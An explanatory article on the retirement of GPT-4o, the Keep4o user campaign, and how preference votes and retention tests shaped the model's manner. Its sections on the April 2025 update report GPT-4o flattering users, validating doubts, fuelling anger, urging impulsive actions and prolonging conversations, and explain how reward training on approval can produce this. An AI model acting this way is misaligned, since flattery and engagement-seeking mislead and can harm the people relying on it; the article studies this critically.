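# The user campaigns to keep GPT-4o, and how user attachment shapes later AI models

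## GPT-4o and what it means to retire a model

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The American company OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024 and made it the standard model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a newer model, GPT-5, but users objected so loudly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. The protest grew into a movement called Keep4o, named after the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

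The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni", because the model handles text, sound and images together. Before it, a spoken conversation with ChatGPT went through three models. One turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Because the middle model handled only text, it could not hear the speaker's tone of voice, laugh or sing. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), describes a single network that replaces all three and answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for the chain built on GPT-4. GPT-4o only matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code. The larger change for most people was probably that OpenAI included GPT-4o in the free plan, so they no longer had to pay for a model of GPT-4's level.

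GPT-4o's announcement also attracted subscribers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's net revenue from mobile apps rose 22% that day, and that its monthly total first passed $20 million in May 2024.

Wu also calculated that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, from its launch to the arrival of GPT-5, and that 641 days passed between its launch and its removal in February 2026. Its run as the default was the longest of any model, excluding the original ChatGPT model. The 641 days include the short gap in August 2025, after which OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to paying users. Users on the free plan lost it after day 451. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives some business and education customers longer, until 3 April 2026, to use it inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer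 sets up for a particular job.

### The app and the API

Most people use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT, an app in which OpenAI chooses which models to offer and adds its own standing instructions, a memory of the user and a record of past chats. Developers use the API, which lets their own software send text to a model and get text back. They name the model in each request and pay by the amount of text.

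Retiring a model means removing it from a service, so a model can be retired from ChatGPT and from the API on different dates. In August 2025, people lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT as soon as their account received GPT-5, with no notice period, as Willison (2025) noted in his blog post *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. GPT-4o remained available through the API.

In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, which include the chat versions. Preview models can be retired with about two weeks' notice, and any model can be retired sooner for safety or legal compliance. Under this policy, a model is "deprecated" when OpenAI announces its retirement and "shut down" when it stops taking requests. OpenAI uses the terms more loosely on its help page for ChatGPT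 users, which says GPT-4o was "deprecated" on 13 February 2026, the day it was removed from the app.

None of these words means that anyone deletes the model. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the end of requests through the standard API, and it invites developers who want to use a model after that date to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity. Ordinary users don't have that option. They also can't run a private copy, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's parameters, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model writes. OpenAI did publish the parameters of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which is called releasing open weights. It did so on 5 August 2025, two days before it took GPT-4o away.

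### One name, several models

Software that depends on a model needs the model to stay the same, so OpenAI sells snapshots, which are fixed versions with dates in their names. The text version of GPT-4o has three, from May, August and November 2024. The undated name "gpt-4o" points to one of them. In spring 2025 it pointed to the August 2024 snapshot while ChatGPT ran a newer version, according to a post in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

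The newer model was called chatgpt-4o-latest in the API. OpenAI's reference page, *ChatGPT-4o*, describes it as the "GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT", and the model behind the name changed whenever OpenAI updated the app. In March 2025, Willison noted that it cost twice as much per unit of input as the ordinary GPT-4o, and he called it risky to build on because it tended to change without warning. OpenAI still sells a version that changes in this way, now under the name chat-latest.

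OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several updates to GPT-4o in the app. On 12 August 2024, OpenAI introduced a version that users "tend to prefer", but said it could not yet describe in detail how the answers differed. An update in September 2024 concerned uploaded files and memory, and one in November aimed at more natural writing for paying users. In January 2025, OpenAI moved the model's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, and the model began to use more emoji. The update of 27 March 2025 reduced emoji use and, according to OpenAI, made GPT-4o feel "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". OpenAI released another update on 25 April and withdrew it four days later because the answers had become too agreeable.

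A subscriber who used GPT-4o from its launch to the summer of 2025 talked with at least seven versions under that name. When such a person says they miss GPT-4o, they most likely mean a late version. Judging by the release notes, the model OpenAI removed in August 2025 was roughly the March 2025 version, since the company had undone the April update and recorded only a small fix to the image tool after that.

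That late version has no dated snapshot. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks", and the forum post gave a provisional name, gpt-4o-2025-XX. Wu found that no such model had appeared as of August 2026 and that the November 2024 snapshot was still the most recent. The 2025 version of GPT-4o was available only in ChatGPT and as chatgpt-4o-latest, and OpenAI ended access through both within a week of each other.

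| Name | What it was | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | The version OpenAI kept updating | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | The same moving version, sold through the API | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot from launch | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot from August 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot from November 2024, the last one | 14 January 2027 |

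In its notice of 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that in the API there were "no changes at this time". That was true of the fixed snapshots, but OpenAI had told developers in November 2025 that chatgpt-4o-latest would end on 17 February. Anyone who turned to the API for GPT-4o after that date therefore found a model from 2024, without the following year's changes. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that the last two snapshots will shut down three months later.

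The name GPT-4o can also refer to ChatGPT's voice mode and image generator, which use a similar base model. OpenAI counts them as different models from the text GPT-4o, and kept them running when it retired the text model, which is the one the campaigns were about.

### Where a model's manner comes from

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It can then continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it has no settled way of talking to a person. It gets one in the second stage, post-training, when developers show it examples of good answers and then use people's choices between answers to push it further toward what people like.

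Those choices are the preference data: records of which of two answers a person preferred, or of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training needs judgements on far more answers than people could ever read, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. It gives each answer a score. In the common form of the method, the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

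P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. The developer then repeatedly adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores.

The score doesn't record why people preferred an answer, so an answer they chose because it praised their idea is reinforced just as much as one they chose because it was correct. This is one way a model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update because of sycophancy. The company has said little about its methods for GPT-4o. In its August 2024 note, it mentions adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods "based on user feedback, offline evaluations, and more".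 This shows that OpenAI used users' reactions, but not how much weight it gave them.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular model, or with the persona it presents, that builds up over many conversations. It differs from preferring one answer over another. Someone can also depend on a model for purely practical reasons, such as having spent months fitting their work to how it behaves. In both cases, another model may be a poor substitute even if it does better on tests.

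Users had lost AI companions before GPT-4o was retired, and researchers had studied their reactions. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users took the change as the death of their companion, according to one case study. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) compares that case with the loss of GPT-4o. Banks (2024) studied the closure of another companion app, Soulmate. Its users spoke of deletion, departure or death, and some tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. Replika and Soulmate sold companionship, whereas OpenAI withdrew one model from a general-purpose service that kept running.

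### Why the same prompt feels different

When OpenAI retires a model in ChatGPT, users keep their conversations, memory and settings because these belong to the account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Old GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5 in August 2025, and in later models in the same line after February 2026. However, many people found that the new model did not pick up where the old one had stopped.

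The reason is that ChatGPT's memory is text supplied to the model. For each message, ChatGPT combines OpenAI's standing instructions, some saved facts about the user, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text. The model turns this text into a probability for every possible next piece of a reply, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, which are different in a new model. Given the same saved facts and the same news about a bad day at work, one model may put a high probability on a word of sympathy and another on a numbered list of steps.

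Small differences also add up. Each reply becomes part of the text for the next one, and the user answers a cooler reply more coolly, so two models that start from the same history can respond very differently after ten exchanges. But a long history also contains many replies in the old model's style, which a new model will continue to some extent. Users who paste old conversations or detailed persona descriptions into a new model therefore have some hope of recovering that style, though this imitation from examples competes with what post-training has taught the new model about how to answer.

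Part of a model's manner is easier to change because it comes from the standing instructions. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 more conversational by rewriting the instructions that set its default personality. People who look for their old ChatGPT in the API can find that even an identical model sounds different without the app's instructions and memory. GPT-5 added another source of variation with routing, which automatically chooses the model that answers each message. Willison reported in the first days after its release that routing made replies much less predictable, since two prompts in one conversation could go to different models.

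Users could keep their conversations with GPT-4o, but the parameters that produced its replies remained with OpenAI. To preserve any of the model's manner, OpenAI had to keep it running or train a successor to behave similarly. Users can campaign publicly for either, and they also continually signal their preferences through votes, ratings, return visits and cancellations. Which of these channels allow users' attachment to decide which behaviours of a model continue?

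## How user votes and retention tests formed GPT-4o's manner

Users' choices shaped GPT-4o before its release, according to people who worked on it, more than a year before anyone campaigned to keep it. OpenAI trained the model on the answers that people picked. When choosing between finished versions of an update, the company also considered which one brought people back. These methods could produce a flattering chatbot even if OpenAI did not intend to make one. In April 2025 they led to an update so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Its explanations of that failure are probably the most detailed account it has given of how it trained GPT-4o.

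### From a click to a habit

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same message and asks the user which is better. Developers train the reward model on many such choices. The formula that links its scores, r, to the choices is called the Bradley–Terry model, and statisticians also use it to rank competitors from the results of their matches (exp(x) means e to the power x):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

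Suppose ChatGPT gives two answers to a question about a business plan. Answer A praises the plan and then lists its risks, while answer B only lists the risks. Of 100 people who see both, 60 pick A. The reward model starts by scoring the answers equally, so it predicts an even split. Each pick of A widens A's lead in score and each pick of B narrows it, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other answer. Once the model predicts 60% for A, the 60 picks of A push the lead up by 60 × 0.4 = 24 units and the 40 picks of B push it down by 40 × 0.6 = 24 units, so the scores settle with A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points.

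The next step, in which the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores, can magnify a lead of 0.4 points. In the textbook version of the method, a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier way of writing. Training to the limit then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.4/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot used to write A and B equally often, a β of 1 leads it to write A about 60% of the time, which matches the share of voters who preferred A. With β at 0.1, it writes A about 98% of the time, so the 40% who preferred B, the answer without praise, would almost never get it.

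These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its settings for GPT-4o, but they show how a mild user preference can become a nearly fixed habit in a model. The habit can also spread to subjects that nobody voted on, because the reward model scores new text by its resemblance to text that people liked. If users voted for replies that praised their business plans, the reward model may also give high scores to praise in a reply about a poem or a family quarrel.

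OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. OpenAI combines the signals, and their relative weights affect the outcome as much as the signals themselves do.

The example of the business plans shows why. Suppose a second signal takes 0.5 points off answer A for undeserved praise. If both signals count equally, B wins by 0.1 points. If the developer doubles the weight of the users' votes, A wins by 0.3 points, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

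### What staff told the Wall Street Journal

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025, is the fullest account of votes in GPT-4o's training. It reported that a shift towards relying on user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. According to the longer text of the story, which Low (2025) reposted on a blog as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, people involved in the training called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". They said that ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distilled form of the choices.

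LUPO's name resembles direct preference optimization, a method OpenAI has offered to outside developers. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* explains that this method trains a model on pairs of responses, and it needs no separate reward model. LUPO seems to have worked differently. One person told the Journal that OpenAI trained a language model to share users' preferences in the side-by-side comparisons, and that one could then put it into the algorithm and "max out the score". That is a fair description of a reward model and the training that follows.

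The number of votes OpenAI collected is less clear. A later Journal story, republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, also reports millions of comparisons between slightly different answers, but gives no daily rate. Over a year, the two accounts could differ by a factor of several hundred. The higher figure is still plausible, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At two million comparisons a day, the average user would see one about every eight months. Heavy users would presumably see them more often, so the votes may not represent everyone equally.

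According to the people quoted in Low, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these votes improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and pick the answer they prefer. OpenAI had entered a version there anonymously before releasing GPT-4o, which topped the site's ranking with record scores on its release.

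LM Arena measures almost the same thing the training rewarded, so a high rank there is weak evidence that the answers had become more accurate or useful. The rank does show that the model also appealed to people outside ChatGPT, who asked their own questions without knowing which model was answering. OpenAI had found a way to make a model that people liked better without making it much more capable.

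Staff also tracked how many people used ChatGPT each day. Internal dashboards showed GPT-4o's contribution, and the company promoted the figures to employees at staff meetings and on Slack. One person who had worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the increase was "like a 'wow' bump". It is hard to say how much of the increase came from the model's manner, because GPT-4o's inclusion in the free plan could have raised daily use by itself.

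Engineers kept using the votes for later updates, though some staff had warned early on that relying on them too heavily could make the model unsafe. The Journal did not name these staff or date their warnings. OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming "overly agreeable". The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from influencing later models too much.

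OpenAI has confirmed part of this account. It has written that it trains models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that whether users like an answer is one of its reward signals, and that it compares versions of a model by showing users answers side by side. Unnamed people are the only sources for the name LUPO, the millions of daily comparisons, the poor return on capability tests and the early warnings. Their account fits what OpenAI has published, but OpenAI did not say in its two posts about the April update that it used the side-by-side choices in training.

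### The update of April 2025

By spring 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers repeated post-training, tested many small changes separately and then combined them into a single model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users give these ratings to a single reply instead of choosing between two. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may give one when the code runs or when ChatGPT takes their side in an argument. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

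OpenAI's explanation of what happened next resembles the example with the doubled weight. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company has not said what that signal measured. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The new model then went through OpenAI's usual review, which ended with an A/B test. OpenAI gave the new version to some users while others kept the old one, and compared how the groups behaved.

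| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reported for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | Long sessions in which experienced staff talked with the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could cause, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No specific result |
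| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among a small number of users | These users seemed to like the model |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The safety evaluations would not have caught it either, because they mostly tested whether malicious users could get something dangerous out of the model, and here the danger was that ChatGPT agreed too readily with users who had done nothing wrong.

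Although a few testers were uneasy, OpenAI relied on the good metrics and went ahead with the release. A week later, it wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

The decision was easier to defend beforehand than it looks now. The AI newsletter Interconnects pointed out that models with odd behaviour are common, that their faults can be very hard to diagnose, and that relying on testers' impressions feels risky. A company that held back every update because a tester had a bad feeling would release very little. But a good A/B result could not show whether the testers were right, because people who enjoy being flattered will rate a flattering model highly.

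OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once. According to To Vima, one person on X asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived, and it answered that they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

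By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which softened the behaviour quickly without any new training. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users had the older model by late Tuesday.

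In the explanation it published that Tuesday, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This could explain why the new version did well in tests but drew complaints, since a compliment may earn a click the first time and become tiresome by the twentieth. But employees who knew the test results told the New York Times that people who had the new version used ChatGPT more, which would be unexpected if they had simply grown tired of the flattery.

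### The version that brought people back

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke under their own names with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, because until then OpenAI had judged its work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

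Engineers had built many candidates for that update, each trained slightly differently. They gave the few with the best intelligence and safety scores to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The article does not give the size of either effect.

In this account, OpenAI used the return rate to help choose among models it had already trained, not necessarily in the training itself. Choosing among five or six candidates can change a model much less than training on millions of votes. But each update built on earlier ones, so if OpenAI chose several this way, the small effects of favouring versions that people came back to more often would have added up.

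A company also learns less from a return visit than it may seem. People come back to a chatbot because it solved their problem, because they have got used to it, or because they feel no one else listens to them. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the Times that a return shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That must be true of a great many visits, but the measure doesn't separate them from the rest.

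OpenAI's Model Behavior team had the job of noticing such differences. It was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which it had helped make warmer over the years. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going, and it validated users in exaggerated language. Prolonging conversations could itself raise the usage figures, so a trait that bothered the team may have been one reason HH did well.

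The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for the model's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements can be true if the discussion never became a formal finding in the launch review, and OpenAI did say that it had been discussing the risk "for a while". Still, the employees' account makes the failure look worse, because in it the team had identified the problem by name before the launch, while OpenAI described only a few people's vague concerns, which the company should have taken more seriously.

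The two accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI wrote in its post that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. The Times reported that OpenAI's teams examined HH on the Monday after the release and found a single cause, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI published its post only four days later and called it an early assessment, so its caution is understandable. In both accounts, user approval had too much influence on the training, and further user approval then helped the update pass its A/B test.

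A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Some experts told the Times they were astounded that OpenAI had no such test in 2025.

### What OpenAI went back to

OpenAI restored an update from late March, known internally as GG. It described GG's behaviour as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written during the episode that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought parts of it were very good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the versions he meant. They report that OpenAI kept it because the company did not want to lose its improvements in maths, science and coding over earlier versions.

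Signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received a series of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the company first noticed the new behaviour through these emails. GG came out at the end of that month, so some of the senders had probably been talking with an earlier version.

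GG matters to the later campaigns because it was roughly the version that people lost in August 2025. Its warmth came partly from a team that wanted a friendlier chatbot and partly from a process that rewarded whatever users approved of, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The people who grew attached to GPT-4o were therefore responding to a manner that other users' choices had already helped select.

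OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, but said it would now announce even small changes and list their known limitations.

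The rule about blocking a launch is the one that would have mattered in April, since it lets a few testers' judgement outweigh a favourable A/B result. It still depends on managers being willing to delay a version that tested well. In its first explanation, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not say how it would measure that. If it used return visits, HH would have come out ahead under the new standard too.

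User approval remained part of OpenAI's plans. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman wrote to staff that ChatGPT should improve through "better use of user signals" and top rankings such as LM Arena. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if it made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The quoted parts of the memo do not establish this, and the Journal reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method and could now benefit from its appeal.

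## The August 2025 removal and OpenAI's reversal

Users had already influenced GPT-4o through votes and return visits, without asking for anything in particular. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on Thursday 7 August 2025, they publicly asked for it back. The company largely agreed, promising on Friday to restore it for subscribers. Some subscribers had it again over the weekend, and on Tuesday 12 August OpenAI returned it to the main menu for everyone on a paid plan.

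### The launch on 7 August

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream, according to *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on its developer forum. Until that day, ChatGPT subscribers could choose a model from a menu called the model picker. It offered GPT-4o, several other models, and reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to make the choice unnecessary. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described it as a "unified system" that answers some questions quickly and spends longer on others.

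About 13 minutes into the stream, a presenter announced that OpenAI would be "deprecating all of our previous models" and proposed to give them "a proper goodbye". In the transcript of The Sun's *OpenAI launches HIGHLY anticipated GPT-5 model as AI race ramps up* (2025), the presenter then asked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 for a heartfelt eulogy to ChatGPT's earlier models, so GPT-4o wrote a farewell to a group that included itself. The presenter called a line of GPT-4o's text generic, praised GPT-5's for its rhythm and personal touch, and said that GPT-5 felt like a "high IQ and EQ friend". OpenAI was claiming that GPT-5 was better at what GPT-4o's admirers valued, but many of them disagreed after trying it.

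The release notes for that day, which Willison quoted, list eight retired models, including GPT-4.5 and o3 as well as GPT-4o. OpenAI also announced on 7 August that it would retire an older voice mode, but it gave users of that feature 30 days' notice. The company evidently knew how to phase something out of ChatGPT, and simply didn't do so for the models. (In September it kept the voice mode after all, because it had heard that the feature was "special to some folks".)

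OpenAI had made some allowance for different tastes by giving GPT-5 four optional personalities. One of them, Listener, was supposed to be warm and laid-back, but users who selected it were still talking to GPT-5.

### The promise on 8 August

On Friday, Altman and several OpenAI researchers and engineers took questions on Reddit. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reported that GPT-4o was the biggest recurring subject. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman called this an "evocative image" and said OpenAI was working on something. Another user wanted to keep both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because each had its own personality and creative rhythm. Altman said the company was looking into it.

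He gave a firm answer at about 11:54 a.m. Pacific time, judging by the update that Willison added to his blog six minutes later. This was less than 26 hours after the livestream began. He said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

Altman repeated the promise that day in a post on X, which Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to offer "legacy models", its term for older models kept available after being replaced. He also promised to double Plus subscribers' usage limits for GPT-5 and explained a technical failure that had made GPT-5 look worse than it was. In another post, quoted in TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model*, he admitted that OpenAI "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's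 qualities mattered to people, though he still thought GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

### When GPT-4o came back

Accounts of how long OpenAI took to reverse its decision range from one day to five, mostly because they date different events. OpenAI promised on Friday 8 August to keep GPT-4o available to Plus users, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reported that day. The model returned to Plus over the weekend, but users had to turn on "show legacy models" in their settings to see it, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* dates the return to 9 August for Plus and Team, a plan for groups. On 12 August, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the model picker on all paid plans, and users no longer had to change a setting to see it.

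Altman's posts from Friday rule out Sunday 10 August, the date some reports give for the promise. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* gives that date, as does a Gizmodo article quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*, which describes a U-turn after 72 hours. Altman was still posting about the older models and higher limits on Sunday, so the reporters probably mistook a later post for the first announcement. Time zones add to the confusion. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) describes one of his posts as Tuesday's but displays it with Wednesday's date.

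The return was also uneven. Dana (2025), in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, wrote that the model appeared on some accounts on 8 or 9 August and disappeared again on the 9th. According to the post, many Plus users, including some in the Czech Republic, never saw the setting. This is one subscriber's report and can't establish how common the problem was, but it helps explain why some people were accusing OpenAI of breaking its promise while others were already using GPT-4o again. Subscribers may have gone without the model for anywhere from a day to most of a week.

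### What OpenAI conceded

People on the free plan did not get any of the removed models back. For subscribers, ChatGPT still used GPT-5 unless they chose another model. When Altman wrote on 12 August that GPT-4o was back "by default", he meant that it appeared in the menu automatically. OpenAI set no minimum period for keeping GPT-4o and did not say how much use it would need to stay available.

Altman added that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed GPT-4o. In an interview the same day, reported by Heath in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Turley said that OpenAI would tell people when and how it would retire a model, as it already did for the API and for large business customers. Neither man told ChatGPT users how long the notice would be. Platformer argued that people should have at least several months to move from one model to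 another.

Advance notice would have spared users the shock and given them time to adapt their work, but it probably would not have prevented their grief. Anthropic gave two months' notice before it shut off three Claude 3 models that summer. About 200 people still held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse on 2 August and mourned its voice and its influence on their lives.

In a longer post around 10 August, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes his remark that many people used ChatGPT as "a sort of therapist or life coach", even if they wouldn't call it that. He admitted a narrower mistake, "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows". He was apologising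 for a badly handled product change, and did not say that OpenAI owed users anything because of their attachment to a model.

At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman said OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout" because it had assumed that nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. He said "a very small percentage" of users were in "parasocial relationships", or one-sided emotional bonds, with models. When asked, he said he had felt "not an ounce" of grief over GPT-4o himself.

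Turley, too, told Heath that the level of attachment had surprised him, though OpenAI had reason to expect some of it. In March, executives had received emails from people who felt uniquely understood by ChatGPT, and the week before the launch OpenAI had written publicly that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The company seems to have treated this dependence as a safety problem to correct in GPT-5, without asking how dependent users would react when GPT-4o disappeared overnight. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reported, said that ChatGPT should be more careful with people who lean on it for life advice, but that suddenly withdrawing what they rely on can also hurt them.

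### Several complaints at once

GPT-4o's removal was one of several things that went wrong that week. GPT-5 had an automatic router, which Altman called the autoswitcher, that was supposed to send simple questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons first. On 7 August the router broke down for what Altman called "a chunk of the day", which he said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users who asked a hard question during that time could get a quick, shallow answer and reasonably conclude that OpenAI had replaced a good model with a bad one.

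The router had apparently made some poor choices even when it worked, since Altman also promised to change the point at which it switches to reasoning. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* listed the router among the chief complaints because many users seemed to get answers without reasoning. Others felt they had lost control or suspected that OpenAI was sending their questions to cheaper models. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) interviewed the computer scientist Jiaxuan You, who thought the router might even split one question between models and join contradictory answers, though he could not confirm it. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were mainly upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

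Several of these complaints had their own remedy, according to Altman's posts and OpenAI's release notes.

| Complaint | What lay behind it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor answers to hard questions | The broken switcher, and a badly placed switching point | Repair and adjustments from 8 August |
| Too little use of GPT-5 for $20 a month | Limits on the Plus plan | A promise on 8 August to double them, then 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking |
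| No control over which model answered | Automatic routing | "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings on 12 August |
| Work that relied on other old models | The removal of o3, GPT-4.1 and others | Access for subscribers on 12 August, though GPT-4.5 only on the $200 Pro plan |
| Short or reserved answers | GPT-5's default style | A warmer version on 15 August |
| The loss of GPT-4o itself | Its removal from ChatGPT | Access for subscribers between 9 and 12 August |

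The last two complaints are the hardest to tell apart, because people with either one would probably have written "bring back 4o". Someone who disliked GPT-5's short answers might have been content with a friendlier GPT-5, while someone who missed GPT-4o as a companion might have rejected any substitute.

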